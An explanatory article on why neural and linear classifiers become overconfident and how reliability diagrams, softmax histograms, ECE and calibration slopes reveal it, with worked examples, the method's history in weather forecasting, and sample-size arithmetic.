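# Overconfidence in neural classifiers and linear models: what reliability diagrams and softmax histograms show, and why finite data causes it

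## What does a classifier's confidence mean?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. Given an email, a photograph or a patient's test results, it returns one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, shirt or coat, healthy or ill. Most classifiers today learn from examples that people have labelled. Most also return a number between 0 and 1 with each label, and this number is the classifier's confidence. Anyone who sees 0.9 beside a diagnosis will expect such diagnoses to be right nine times in ten. This is true of some classifiers, but others are overconfident, meaning they are right much less often than their confidence implies, and neural networks have a reputation for this.

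*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the concern about whether predicted probabilities match outcomes back to weather forecasting. It reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and counts how often rain followed.

### From scores to probabilities

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* gives the example of classifying a 2×2-pixel image as a cat, a chicken or a dog. From the four brightness values, the model computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Logits can't serve as probabilities because they can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. For example, logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog add up to 3.5.

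The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities in two steps. It first raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, all positive. It then divides each of these by their sum, 13.09, which gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier predicts chicken, the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, 0.69.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the gap of 1.2 between chicken and cat makes chicken e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable as cat. With two classes there is only one difference, which equals the log-odds. A difference of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 to 0.88 and a difference of −2 to 0.12.

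Doubling the three logits to 2.0, 4.4 and 0.6 keeps them in the same order, so the prediction is still chicken and accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence rises from 0.69 to 0.90. Softmax turns any logits, even random ones, into positive numbers that sum to 1, but it doesn't guarantee anything about how often "chicken" is the right answer.

Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026) write in *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* that a classifier's outputs can be treated as probabilities if its calibration error is low, meaning that the gap between its confidence and its actual rate of success is small. Using a softmax does not justify treating them that way. People overlook this often enough that *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reprints a list of warnings about it from 2016 to 2024.

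### A linear model beside a small network

Models differ in how they compute the logits. In a linear model (logistic regression for two classes, softmax regression for more), each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel clothing pictures in ten categories, the linear model has one weight for every pairing of a pixel with a category, 7,840 in all, and ten constants. Training adjusts only these numbers, so the boundary between any two classes is always flat, meaning a straight line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three.

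A linear classifier cannot correctly classify all four points in the XOR problem, where each of two inputs is 0 or 1 and the class is "different" when the inputs differ and "same" when they match. Its logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the logits at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as those at (0,1) and (1,0). A correct classifier needs negative logits at the first two points and positive logits at the other two, which would make the totals different.

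A small neural network can compute XOR with two units in a hidden layer between the inputs and the logits. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative, an operation called ReLU. One unit computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁. After ReLU, their outputs sum to 1 when the inputs differ and to 0 when they match. Multiplying that sum by 4 and subtracting 2 gives a logit of +2 for "different" and −2 for "same".

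Networks with larger hidden layers can form far more intricate boundaries. In *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, Liu and Yang (2026) note from earlier work that one finite hidden layer can separate any two bounded classes that lie some positive distance apart, and they prove that some unbounded classes need a second hidden layer. Larger layers also have more adjustable values. A network for the clothing pictures with 512 hidden units has 407,050, about fifty times as many as the linear model.

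A network of roughly this size can learn pure nonsense. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 units, and 1,209,866 adjustable values, went on to reproduce 99.34% of the meaningless training labels. On new pictures it scored 10.61%, which is guessing. They also prove that a suitable network with only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n distinct examples with d inputs each. A model that can fit many different patterns, up to memorising its training labels, is a flexible model. (A linear model can become flexible too, once it has about as many inputs as training examples.)

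### What training minimises

Training usually minimises log loss, also known as cross-entropy, in both kinds of model. The loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. If the picture with probabilities 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10 shows a chicken, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. The loss is large for confident mistakes, and infinite if the model gave the true class a probability of 0.

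Log loss is lowest, in expectation, when the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose a blurry photo has a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt, and the model gives "shirt" the probability q. The expected loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is 0.98 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5, and 0.67 at q = 0.6, its minimum. Flach, in *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration*, proves this in general by showing that if the true probability is p, the slope of the expected loss is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero only where q = p. The result extends to any number of classes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites as standard that expected log loss is minimized if and only if the model recovers the true probabilities.

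The expectation covers the whole population of photos and their labels, but training uses only a finite sample of them, usually with one label each. If the blurry photo occurs once in the training set, with the label "shirt", it adds −log q to the training loss, and that term keeps falling as q rises past 0.6 towards 1. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) states that minimising log loss on data recovers the true probabilities if there are enough samples and certain regularity conditions hold. Barton and colleagues write more loosely that training with cross-entropy guarantees calibrated estimates. This is true for the expected loss but not for the loss on a finite sample, especially when the model is flexible enough to fit each individual label.

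### Label noise

The blurry photo is a case of label noise, which means that identical inputs can carry different labels. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) lists several sources of label noise, including random sensor errors, processes that are themselves random, and human annotators who disagree or make mistakes. More training examples reduce the uncertainty that comes from what a model has not learned, but they do not remove the uncertainty that comes from label noise. With a thousand more copies of the blurry photo, a model could estimate the 60:40 split more precisely, but the split itself would not change.

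Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten cases, three input features and three classes. The last column shows the "calibrated output", which becomes relevant below.

| Input | Cases | Labels in class 1 / 2 / 3 | True probabilities | Model's output | Calibrated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 3) | 4 | 3 / 1 / 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 |
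| (0, 2, 2) | 4 | 0 / 2 / 2 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 |

With only these three features, the lowest possible average log loss on these cases is 0.64, which a model achieves by outputting the true probabilities. The model in the table has a loss of 1.12, so a better model could reduce the loss by up to 0.48. A fourth feature that distinguished the odd case in the first row from the three otherwise identical ones would lower the 0.64 minimum.

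The noise in this table is easy to see because the inputs repeat. In a collection of photographs, hardly any two inputs are identical, so the same kind of noise can be present but harder to see.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. A model is overconfident where its accuracy is lower than its confidence, and underconfident where its accuracy is higher. The model in the table is overconfident in every row. In the first row, its confidence is 0.9 but it is right in three cases out of four. In the other two rows, it predicts class 1 with a confidence of 0.6 and is right in one case out of six.

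Classifiers can also be underconfident. Kirven (2020), in *Prediction Scores are not Probabilities*, trained a small two-layer network on XOR data and tested it on fifty times as much data. About 95% of all its predictions were correct, but 100% of those with a score of around 0.80 were correct.

Calibration is defined over groups of predictions. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. To judge it, we would have to check how often it rained across many days with the same forecast. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that a calibrated classifier can therefore be far from the true probabilities at individual inputs. For example, the last column of the table replaces each of the model's outputs with the actual class frequencies among all the cases that received that output, so it is calibrated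 by construction. Yet it gives class 3 a probability of 0.33 for the input (2, 2, 2), where the true value is 0, because the original model gave the same output for that input and a different one.

The definition also ignores every class except the predicted one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this version, confidence calibration, as the most common of three. Class-wise calibration checks the probabilities of each class separately, and multiclass calibration requires the probabilities of all classes to be right together. The distinction can matter a great deal in medicine. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a harmless condition, 0.3 to a mild one and 0.1 to a deadly one. The 0.6 may be right even if the other two probabilities should be swapped.

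### Calibration and accuracy

A model can be calibrated and still be useless, because calibration doesn't require it to distinguish between cases. Flach gives an example with thirty cases, twenty in one class and ten in the other. The model ignores its input and always gives the first class a probability of 2/3, which is the base rate, or the share of all cases that belong to that class. Its confidence is always 0.67 and its accuracy is also 0.67, so it is perfectly calibrated.

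A second model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 in all thirty cases. It makes no mistakes, but its confidence is 0.1 below its accuracy, so it is worse calibrated than the base-rate predictor. Choosing on calibration alone would therefore favour the base-rate predictor, which doesn't separate the classes. Log loss correctly favours the second model, with a loss of 0.11 against 0.64, because it penalises failure to separate the classes as well as a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

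Accurate models can also be overconfident, which is the more dangerous error. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in a hundred classes, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an old five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet, a more recent design. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

### Training, held-out and test data

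These checks are of little use on the examples a model was trained on. The network that memorised random labels was right on more than 99% of its training pictures and no better than chance on new ones. Practitioners therefore split their labelled data. Barton and colleagues used 70% of their spectra to train the models' weights. They used another 15%, the held-out data (or validation set), to choose the model's settings and decide when to stop training. They compared the finished models on the remaining 15%, the test set. The validation and test sets have to be separate because a model chosen for doing well on one set of cases will tend to score better on those cases than on others.

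The usual procedure draws all three parts from the same source, so a good test result is evidence only about new cases from that source. The astronomers balanced their classes artificially, with as many examples of rare objects as of common ones, but the classifier will be used on data from a survey telescope, where the mix will be much more skewed. They warn that their tests may therefore overstate performance on the rare classes and understate the overall uncertainty.

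## How do softmax histograms and reliability diagrams reveal overconfidence?

A softmax histogram shows only how confident the classifier was in its predictions on the test set, while a reliability diagram compares those confidences with the share of predictions that were right.

### Drawing the plots

Both plots divide the confidence scale into bins, usually of equal width, such as 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0, and each prediction goes into the bin that contains its confidence. Guo and colleagues assign a value on a border to the lower bin, so a confidence of exactly 0.9 belongs to 0.8–0.9. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide with code, follows the same rule but puts a confidence of exactly 0 in the first bin, because some methods for correcting confidence output exactly 0 or 1. The lowest bins are often empty because the highest of K probabilities that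 sum to 1 can't be below 1/K. With two classes, for example, no prediction has a confidence under 0.5.

The softmax histogram has one bar per bin, and the height of the bar is the number of predictions in the bin. The reliability diagram needs two more numbers for each bin m, where n_m is the number of predictions in it:

acc(m) = (number of correct predictions in bin m) / n_m

conf(m) = (sum of the confidences in bin m) / n_m

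Each bin then becomes a dot or a bar, with its mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal.

Two common summary numbers come from the same bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin. With n predictions in total,

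ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

MCE = max |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Both formulas take the absolute value of each gap, so an ECE of 10 percentage points doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but the reliability diagram does.

### A worked example

The table below shows hypothetical results for a linear model and a neural network that each classified the same 1,000 test cases into two classes.

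| Confidence bin | Linear: cases | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Network: cases | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 112 | 0.56 | 50 | 0.55 | 26 | 0.52 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 250 | 0.65 | 160 | 0.64 | 60 | 0.65 | 35 | 0.58 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 250 | 0.75 | 185 | 0.74 | 80 | 0.75 | 52 | 0.65 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 168 | 0.84 | 130 | 0.85 | 92 | 0.71 |
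| 0.9–1.0 | 100 | 0.94 | 93 | 0.93 | 680 | 0.98 | 564 | 0.83 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.724 | 718 | 0.718 | 1,000 | 0.903 | 769 | 0.769 |

The columns of case counts are the two histograms. The linear model's histogram is low and broad, with 700 predictions between 0.5 and 0.8 and only 100 above 0.9. The network's histogram rises steeply to the right, with 680 predictions above 0.9.

Each dot in the reliability diagrams plots a bin's mean confidence horizontally and its accuracy vertically. All five of the linear model's dots lie within 0.01 of the diagonal. The network's dots all lie below it, and the gap widens from 0.03 in the lowest bin to 0.15 in the highest. When the network is 98% confident, it is wrong 17% of the time, more than eight times the 2% its confidence implies.

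The linear model's ECE and MCE are both 1.0 point. The network's ECE is 13.4 points, of which the top bin contributes 10.2, and its MCE is 15.1. The network is still more accurate, at 76.9% against the linear model's 71.8%, so it is the better choice when only the labels are needed.

Some people place each dot at the midpoint of its bin instead of at the mean confidence, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) note in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*. That would move the network's last dot from 0.98 to 0.95 and shrink the visible gap from 0.15 to 0.12.

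### What each plot leaves out

The network's histogram alone can't show that the network is overconfident, because it is drawn without using the correct answers. If 666 of the 680 predictions in the top bin had been right, the histogram would have looked the same, and the network would have been almost perfectly calibrated in that bin.

On an easy task, a calibrated model's softmax histogram should have most of its predictions near 1. Guo and colleagues tested a network that misclassified only 1.98% of photographs of house numbers. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.44 percentage points, so its average confidence must have been about 98%.

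A quick check for overconfidence is to compare the histogram's mean confidence with the overall accuracy. Two vertical lines on the histogram can show both. In the constructed example, the linear model's mean confidence is 72.4% and its accuracy is 71.8%. The network's mean confidence is 90.3%, 13.4 points above its accuracy. Medical researchers similarly compare the average predicted risk with the observed rate. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calls this "mean calibration" and lists it among the most important measures for risk prediction models.

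The network's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 13.4 points, which equals its ECE because the network is overconfident in every bin. When a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the gaps partly cancel in the comparison of averages but not in the ECE. Flach gives an example with thirty predictions in which the occupied bins have mean confidences of 0.38, 0.56, 0.75 and 0.95 and accuracies of 0.43, 0.30, 0.45 and 1.00. The classifier is overconfident in the middle two bins and underconfident in the outer two. Its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 18 points, but its ECE is 21 points. In the worst case, the gaps cancel completely, and a badly calibrated model has an average confidence equal to its accuracy.

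A reliability diagram has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't show how many predictions each dot represents. Suppose the constructed network kept the same confidence and accuracy in every bin but had its bin counts in reverse order, with 680 predictions in the lowest bin and 50 in the highest. The diagram would not change, but the ECE would fall from 13.4 points to 5.3.

The house-number network is a real example of this. Its MCE was 19.4 points, so one dot was far from the diagonal, but its ECE was only 0.44 points, so that dot's bin held at most about 2.3% of the predictions. Guo and colleagues warn that MCE is very sensitive to the choice of bins and less suited to small test sets.

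Weather forecasts from the 1960s show the same problem. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on how well people judge probabilities, reproduces curves for rain forecasts that the US Weather Bureau collected in 1967 and 1968. The curve for the period immediately ahead follows the diagonal closely. The curves for later periods appear to stray far from it, but few forecasts lie behind the parts farthest from the diagonal, because forecasters rarely gave high probabilities for those periods. The average error was 3 points for the first period and only 5 for the third.

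Plotting the counts beside the diagram solves this problem. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, this is the traditional practice, usually with the same bins for the counts and the diagram. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* plots the number of cases in each bin below the diagram, on a logarithmic scale so that nearly empty bins stay visible.

A more informative version splits the histogram into correct and incorrect predictions, as in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026). If the confidence is useful for decisions, correct predictions should dominate at high confidence and errors should be concentrated at lower confidence. However, 116 of the constructed network's 231 errors have a confidence above 0.9. The linear model makes more errors, 282, but only 7 of them are above 0.9. Anyone who checked by hand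 only the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or lower would miss about half of the network's errors.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of large language models, combines the reliability diagram and histograms in one figure. A smooth curve replaces the dots and is thicker where there are more predictions. A cross marks the mean confidence and overall accuracy, and histograms of the correct and incorrect answers run along the bottom.

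Even a combined plot depends on how its author grouped the predictions. Flach shows this with eight rain forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, where it rained after the fourth and after the last three. With two bins of four forecasts each, the forecaster looks perfect, because the mean forecast is 0.25 in the first bin, where it rained one time in four, and 0.75 in the second, where it rained three times in four. With four smaller bins, none of the dots lies on the diagonal and the ECE is 10 points. Dimitriadis and colleagues found the same problem with 92 real rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, where changing from 9 bins to 10 or 11 produced drastically different diagrams. Small samples make this worse, because chance alone moves the dots.

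Pooling different kinds of cases can also hide errors in opposite directions. In a 1960 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, five listeners tried to identify words through noise and rated how sure they were. All five appeared well calibrated when their results were averaged over all the words. Separate curves for each word showed that the listeners tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to hear and underconfident about easy ones. Separate diagrams for recognisable groups of cases are therefore worth drawing whenever there are enough data.

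### Reading the shape

The reliability diagrams in the constructed example are top-class diagrams, which plot the confidence in the class the model predicts. For any classifier, dots below the diagonal mean overconfidence and dots above it mean underconfidence. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) applies this rule to language models that work through a problem before they answer.

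Two-class problems allow a different diagram, which is easy to confuse with the first. The researcher chooses one class in advance, such as "rain" or "ill", and plots its predicted probability, from 0 to 1, against how often it occurred. The rain forecast diagrams described above are of this kind. On these diagrams, overconfidence does not mean that the whole curve lies below the diagonal.

The constructed network shows why. Suppose its errors are spread evenly over the two classes, "ill" and "healthy". When it predicts "ill" with a confidence of 0.98, it is right 83% of the time, so there is a dot at (0.98, 0.83), below the diagonal. When it predicts "healthy" with a confidence of 0.98, its probability for "ill" is 0.02, but 17% of those patients are ill, so there is a second dot at (0.02, 0.17), above the diagonal. Both dots are off the diagonal because the model's probabilities are too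 close to 0 or 1.

| Shape of the curve | Top-class diagram | Two-class diagram from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the diagonal throughout | Overconfident | Probabilities of the chosen class too high |
| Above the diagonal throughout | Underconfident | Probabilities of the chosen class too low |
| Above on the left, below on the right | Underconfident at low confidence, overconfident at high | Overconfident |
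| Below on the left, above on the right (S-shaped) | Overconfident at low confidence, underconfident at high | Underconfident |

Weather forecasters have produced all four shapes in the two-class diagram. The data that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected include 4,138 rain forecasts from a 1962 study. In these forecasts, the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high, so the forecasters were overconfident about both dry and wet days.

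In 1,095 forecasts from 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. Their curve lies mostly below the diagonal, which indicates a bias towards rain here but would indicate overconfidence on a top-class diagram.

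*Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports an experiment in St. Louis that produced both of the other two shapes. Over one winter, fourteen forecasters gave 771 sets of probabilities. For rain at a particular place, the low probabilities were slightly too high and the high ones slightly too low, which gives the S-shape of mild underconfidence.

The forecasters also gave the chance of rain anywhere in the area, as measured at twenty rain gauges. This has to be at least as high as the chance at any one gauge, but in 89% of the sets it only equaled the highest single-place forecast. The average forecast was 24%, and it rained somewhere in 33% of the periods, so the curve for these forecasts lay above the diagonal.

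The histogram can give a clue to the shape of the reliability diagram. Flach reprints 2005 results by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana for boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The predicted probabilities clustered in the middle of the histogram, and the reliability diagrams were S-shaped. The models separated the classes better than these mid-range probabilities suggested.

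Some plots mix the two conventions, so the axis labels are worth checking first. *Prediction Scores are not Probabilities* has the probability of one class on the horizontal axis but the share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. A prediction of 0.1 for that class is a prediction of 0.9 for the other, so a calibrated model would be right 90% of the time at both 0.1 and 0.9. The ideal line is V-shaped, falling from 1 to 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and then rising back to 1.

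### The calibration slope

Medical researchers often summarise the two-class diagram with a calibration slope, which, unlike the ECE, needs no bins and distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. They take the log-odds that the model gave each patient and fit a logistic regression to what actually happened. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* writes the regression in this form:

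actual log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

Here b is the calibration slope and a is the intercept. A calibrated model has b = 1 and a = 0. If b is below 1, the predicted log-odds are too far from zero, so low predicted risks are too low and high ones are too high. If b is above 1, the predictions are not extreme enough.

The slopes in the constructed example are about 0.95 for the linear model and 0.41 for the network, assuming every case has the mean confidence of its bin and the errors are again spread evenly over the classes. The network's mean confidence of 0.98 corresponds to log-odds of 3.89. Multiplying this by the slope of 0.41 gives 1.6, or a probability of 0.83, which matches the network's accuracy in that bin.

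Slopes this low occur in practice. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four published models for COVID-19 patients on new data from low- and middle-income countries. The slopes were 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37, so all four models' predictions were too extreme on average.

A slope of 1 doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. Adding 1 to every log-odds of a calibrated model leaves the slope at 1 but makes every probability too high, turning 0.50 into 0.73. The error would show up only in the intercept. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) examined 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly treated it as a measure of calibration.

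The intercept is also easy to misread. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a logistic regression with a slope of 0.56 and an intercept of −1.83. The slope is uncertain (95% interval 0.11 to 1.09) because the test set had only 160 women, 23 of them with the condition. The negative intercept means that the predicted log-odds need lowering, so the predicted risks were too high, although the article concludes that they were too low. The reported ECE of 34 points also fits overestimation, because a model whose average prediction was below a true rate of 14% could not be that far off.

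### From weather forecasts to neural networks

The idea behind the reliability diagram goes back at least to 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that every weather forecast should carry a number for how sure the forecaster was. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that, among 1,951 of Cooke's predictions, those with a weight of 5 ("almost certain") were right 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for those with a 4 and 78.7% for those with a 3 ("doubtful"). Meteorologists long regarded Cooke's work as the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasting, but *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) points to earlier work.

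Cooke's weights were grades rather than probabilities, so they could not be compared with a diagonal. According to Winkler and Murphy, a private weather service in Hartford, Connecticut, began issuing probabilities of rain in 1955, and the US National Weather Service started a nationwide programme in 1965. Winkler and Murphy's 1975 report plots such probabilities against the observed frequency of rain, with a 45-degree line for reference.

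Guo and colleagues cite a statistics paper from 1983 for the diagram, while *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) cites work by Murphy and Winkler from 1977, but both sources came after the 1975 plot. Psychologists also had an early version. In 1958 Adams and Adams trained people to judge their own certainty by showing them their calibration curves after each session. Forecasters still use the diagram, and the UK's Met Office publishes reliability diagrams for its long-range forecasts of temperature and rainfall.

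The figure that made both plots familiar in machine learning appeared in 2017. For their comparison of LeNet and the ResNet on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues placed the two histograms side by side, with the reliability diagrams underneath. LeNet's bars roughly followed the diagonal, while the ResNet's fell below it. The paper's tables give the numbers, using 15 bins:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | MCE |
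|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 55.1% | 4.9 points | 10.3 points |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 72.2% | 16.5 points | 35.5 points |

The ResNet's poor calibration surprised Guo and colleagues because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks.

The figure can't show what causes the overconfidence, because the two networks differ in depth and in many other ways. It also covers only image classifiers of its time. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the most recent image models they tested were among the best calibrated.

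## How many test cases does a reliability diagram need?

Even a perfectly calibrated model's points miss the diagonal on a finite test set. If such a model makes 50 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, it gets 40 right on average, but 36 or 44 would not be unusual. A diagram therefore needs enough test cases to distinguish real miscalibration from chance variation.

### Noise in a single dot

Suppose that each prediction in a bin is right with probability p, independently of the others. Scored as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, one prediction has a variance of p(1 − p). The number of correct predictions among n_m has a variance of n_m × p(1 − p), and dividing that number by n_m to get the accuracy divides the variance by n_m². The standard error of the bin's accuracy is therefore

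SE = √( p(1 − p) / n_m )

If each prediction in a bin has probability p = 0.8 of being correct, the standard error of the bin's accuracy is 5.7 percentage points with 50 cases and 0.57 points with 5,000. The accuracy falls within about two standard errors of p in 95% of test sets. Estimating p to within 5 points with that reliability takes about 250 cases in the bin, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 1,540. Ten equally full bins would need 2,500 cases for 5-point precision, and real bins are rarely equally full.

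The table applies the formula to the constructed example of a linear model and a network with 1,000 test cases. Each range would contain a calibrated model's accuracy about 90% of the time.

| Confidence bin | Linear: range if calibrated | Actual accuracy | Network: range if calibrated | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.49–0.61 | 0.56 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.64 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.58 |
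| 0.7–0.8 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67–0.83 | 0.65 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.81–0.89 | 0.84 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.83 |

All five of the linear model's dots and the network's two lowest dots are inside their ranges. Those two network dots are based on only 50 and 60 cases, so their gaps of 3 and 7 points could be due to chance. The network's top dot is 28 standard errors below the diagonal, so chance can't explain the overconfidence there.

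### Noise in the ECE

The ECE adds up the absolute gaps, so chance errors above and below the diagonal accumulate instead of cancelling. A normally distributed error has an average absolute size of √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard error. A calibrated model with accuracy p_m in bin m should therefore show an ECE of about

0.8 × Σ (n_m / n) × √( p_m(1 − p_m) / n_m )

With B equally full bins that all have accuracy p, this simplifies to 0.8 × √( B p(1 − p) / n ). With 1,000 cases, 15 bins and an accuracy of 0.8, each bin holds about 67 cases, and its measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.9 points. The expected ECE is then 3.9 points, even though the true calibration error is zero. With 10,000 cases, the expected ECE falls to 1.2 points, and getting it below 1 point takes about 15,300 cases.

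A calibrated model with the linear model's bins would have an average ECE of about 2.3 points, so the linear model's 1.0 point is indistinguishable from zero. With the network's bins, a calibrated model would average about 1.5 points, far below the network's 13.4. Noise barely inflates an ECE that large, because chance enlarges some gaps between confidence and accuracy and shrinks others by similar amounts.

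The 2017 comparison by Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-100. By the same arithmetic, a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of at most about 1.5 points on average. LeNet, the older network whose bars roughly followed the diagonal, had an error of 4.9 points, so it was not perfectly calibrated either.

Minderer and colleagues show that the inflation also tends to be smaller for more accurate models, partly because whether they are right varies less from case to case. They tested a family of image networks on 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, after correcting each network's average confidence. The more accurate networks looked worse calibrated than the less accurate ones with 15 bins, but better calibrated with 5,000 bins of eight photographs each. At eight cases per bin, a calibrated model with an accuracy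 of 0.8 would show an ECE of more than 11 points, so the second ranking mostly reflects noise.

### The choice of bins

Using few bins limits noise but can hide real errors. Suppose the 0.8–0.9 bin holds 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.82, of which 92 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.88, of which 78 are right. The mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the dot lies on the diagonal. Splitting the bin at 0.85 shows that the model is underconfident by 10 percentage points in the lower half and overconfident by 10 in the upper half.

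In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also prove that for any set of bins there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 49 points. They then measured an ImageNet classifier on 25,000 photographs after a standard correction of its confidences. Its calibration error appeared to be about 2 points with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins, an increase they report as statistically significant. An increase with the number of bins doesn't by itself prove hidden error, because the noise increases too.

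Analysts also have to choose between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of cases. Equal-width bins fill very unevenly when a model is overconfident. Viti and Holler (2026) point this out in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* for models that label every pixel of an image. The constructed network has 680 of its 1,000 predictions in one bin. With five equal-count bins of 200, three would lie entirely above 0.9, where most of the predictions are, and the noise would be more even across bins. The diagram would show less detail at low confidence, where the network has few cases.

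Dimitriadis and colleagues found that even with the same number of cases in each bin, a reliability diagram could change greatly with the number of bins, typically because several cases at the border between bins share the same forecast value.

### Consistency bars

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed drawing the expected noise into the diagram as consistency bars. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, compute them by simulation:

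1. Draw as many confidences as there are test cases, at random and with replacement, from the model's actual confidences.
2. For each one, simulate a right or wrong answer, with the confidence as the probability of a right one.
3. Sort these simulated predictions into bins and compute the gap in each bin.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and draw a bar in each bin from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated gaps.

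The simulated model is calibrated by construction, so the bars show how much its dots would vary by chance. Each dot of a calibrated model has about a 10% chance of falling outside its bar, so with 15 bins, one or two such dots are expected by chance.

The same simulations provide a test of the whole diagram. The p-value for the hypothesis of perfect calibration is the share of simulated ECEs at least as large as the actual one. A small p-value means the model is probably miscalibrated, but not necessarily badly, because a large enough test set exposes even trivial errors. When Vaicenavicius and colleagues followed LeNet through training on handwritten digits, the test quite consistently flagged the versions with the best log loss as miscalibrated.

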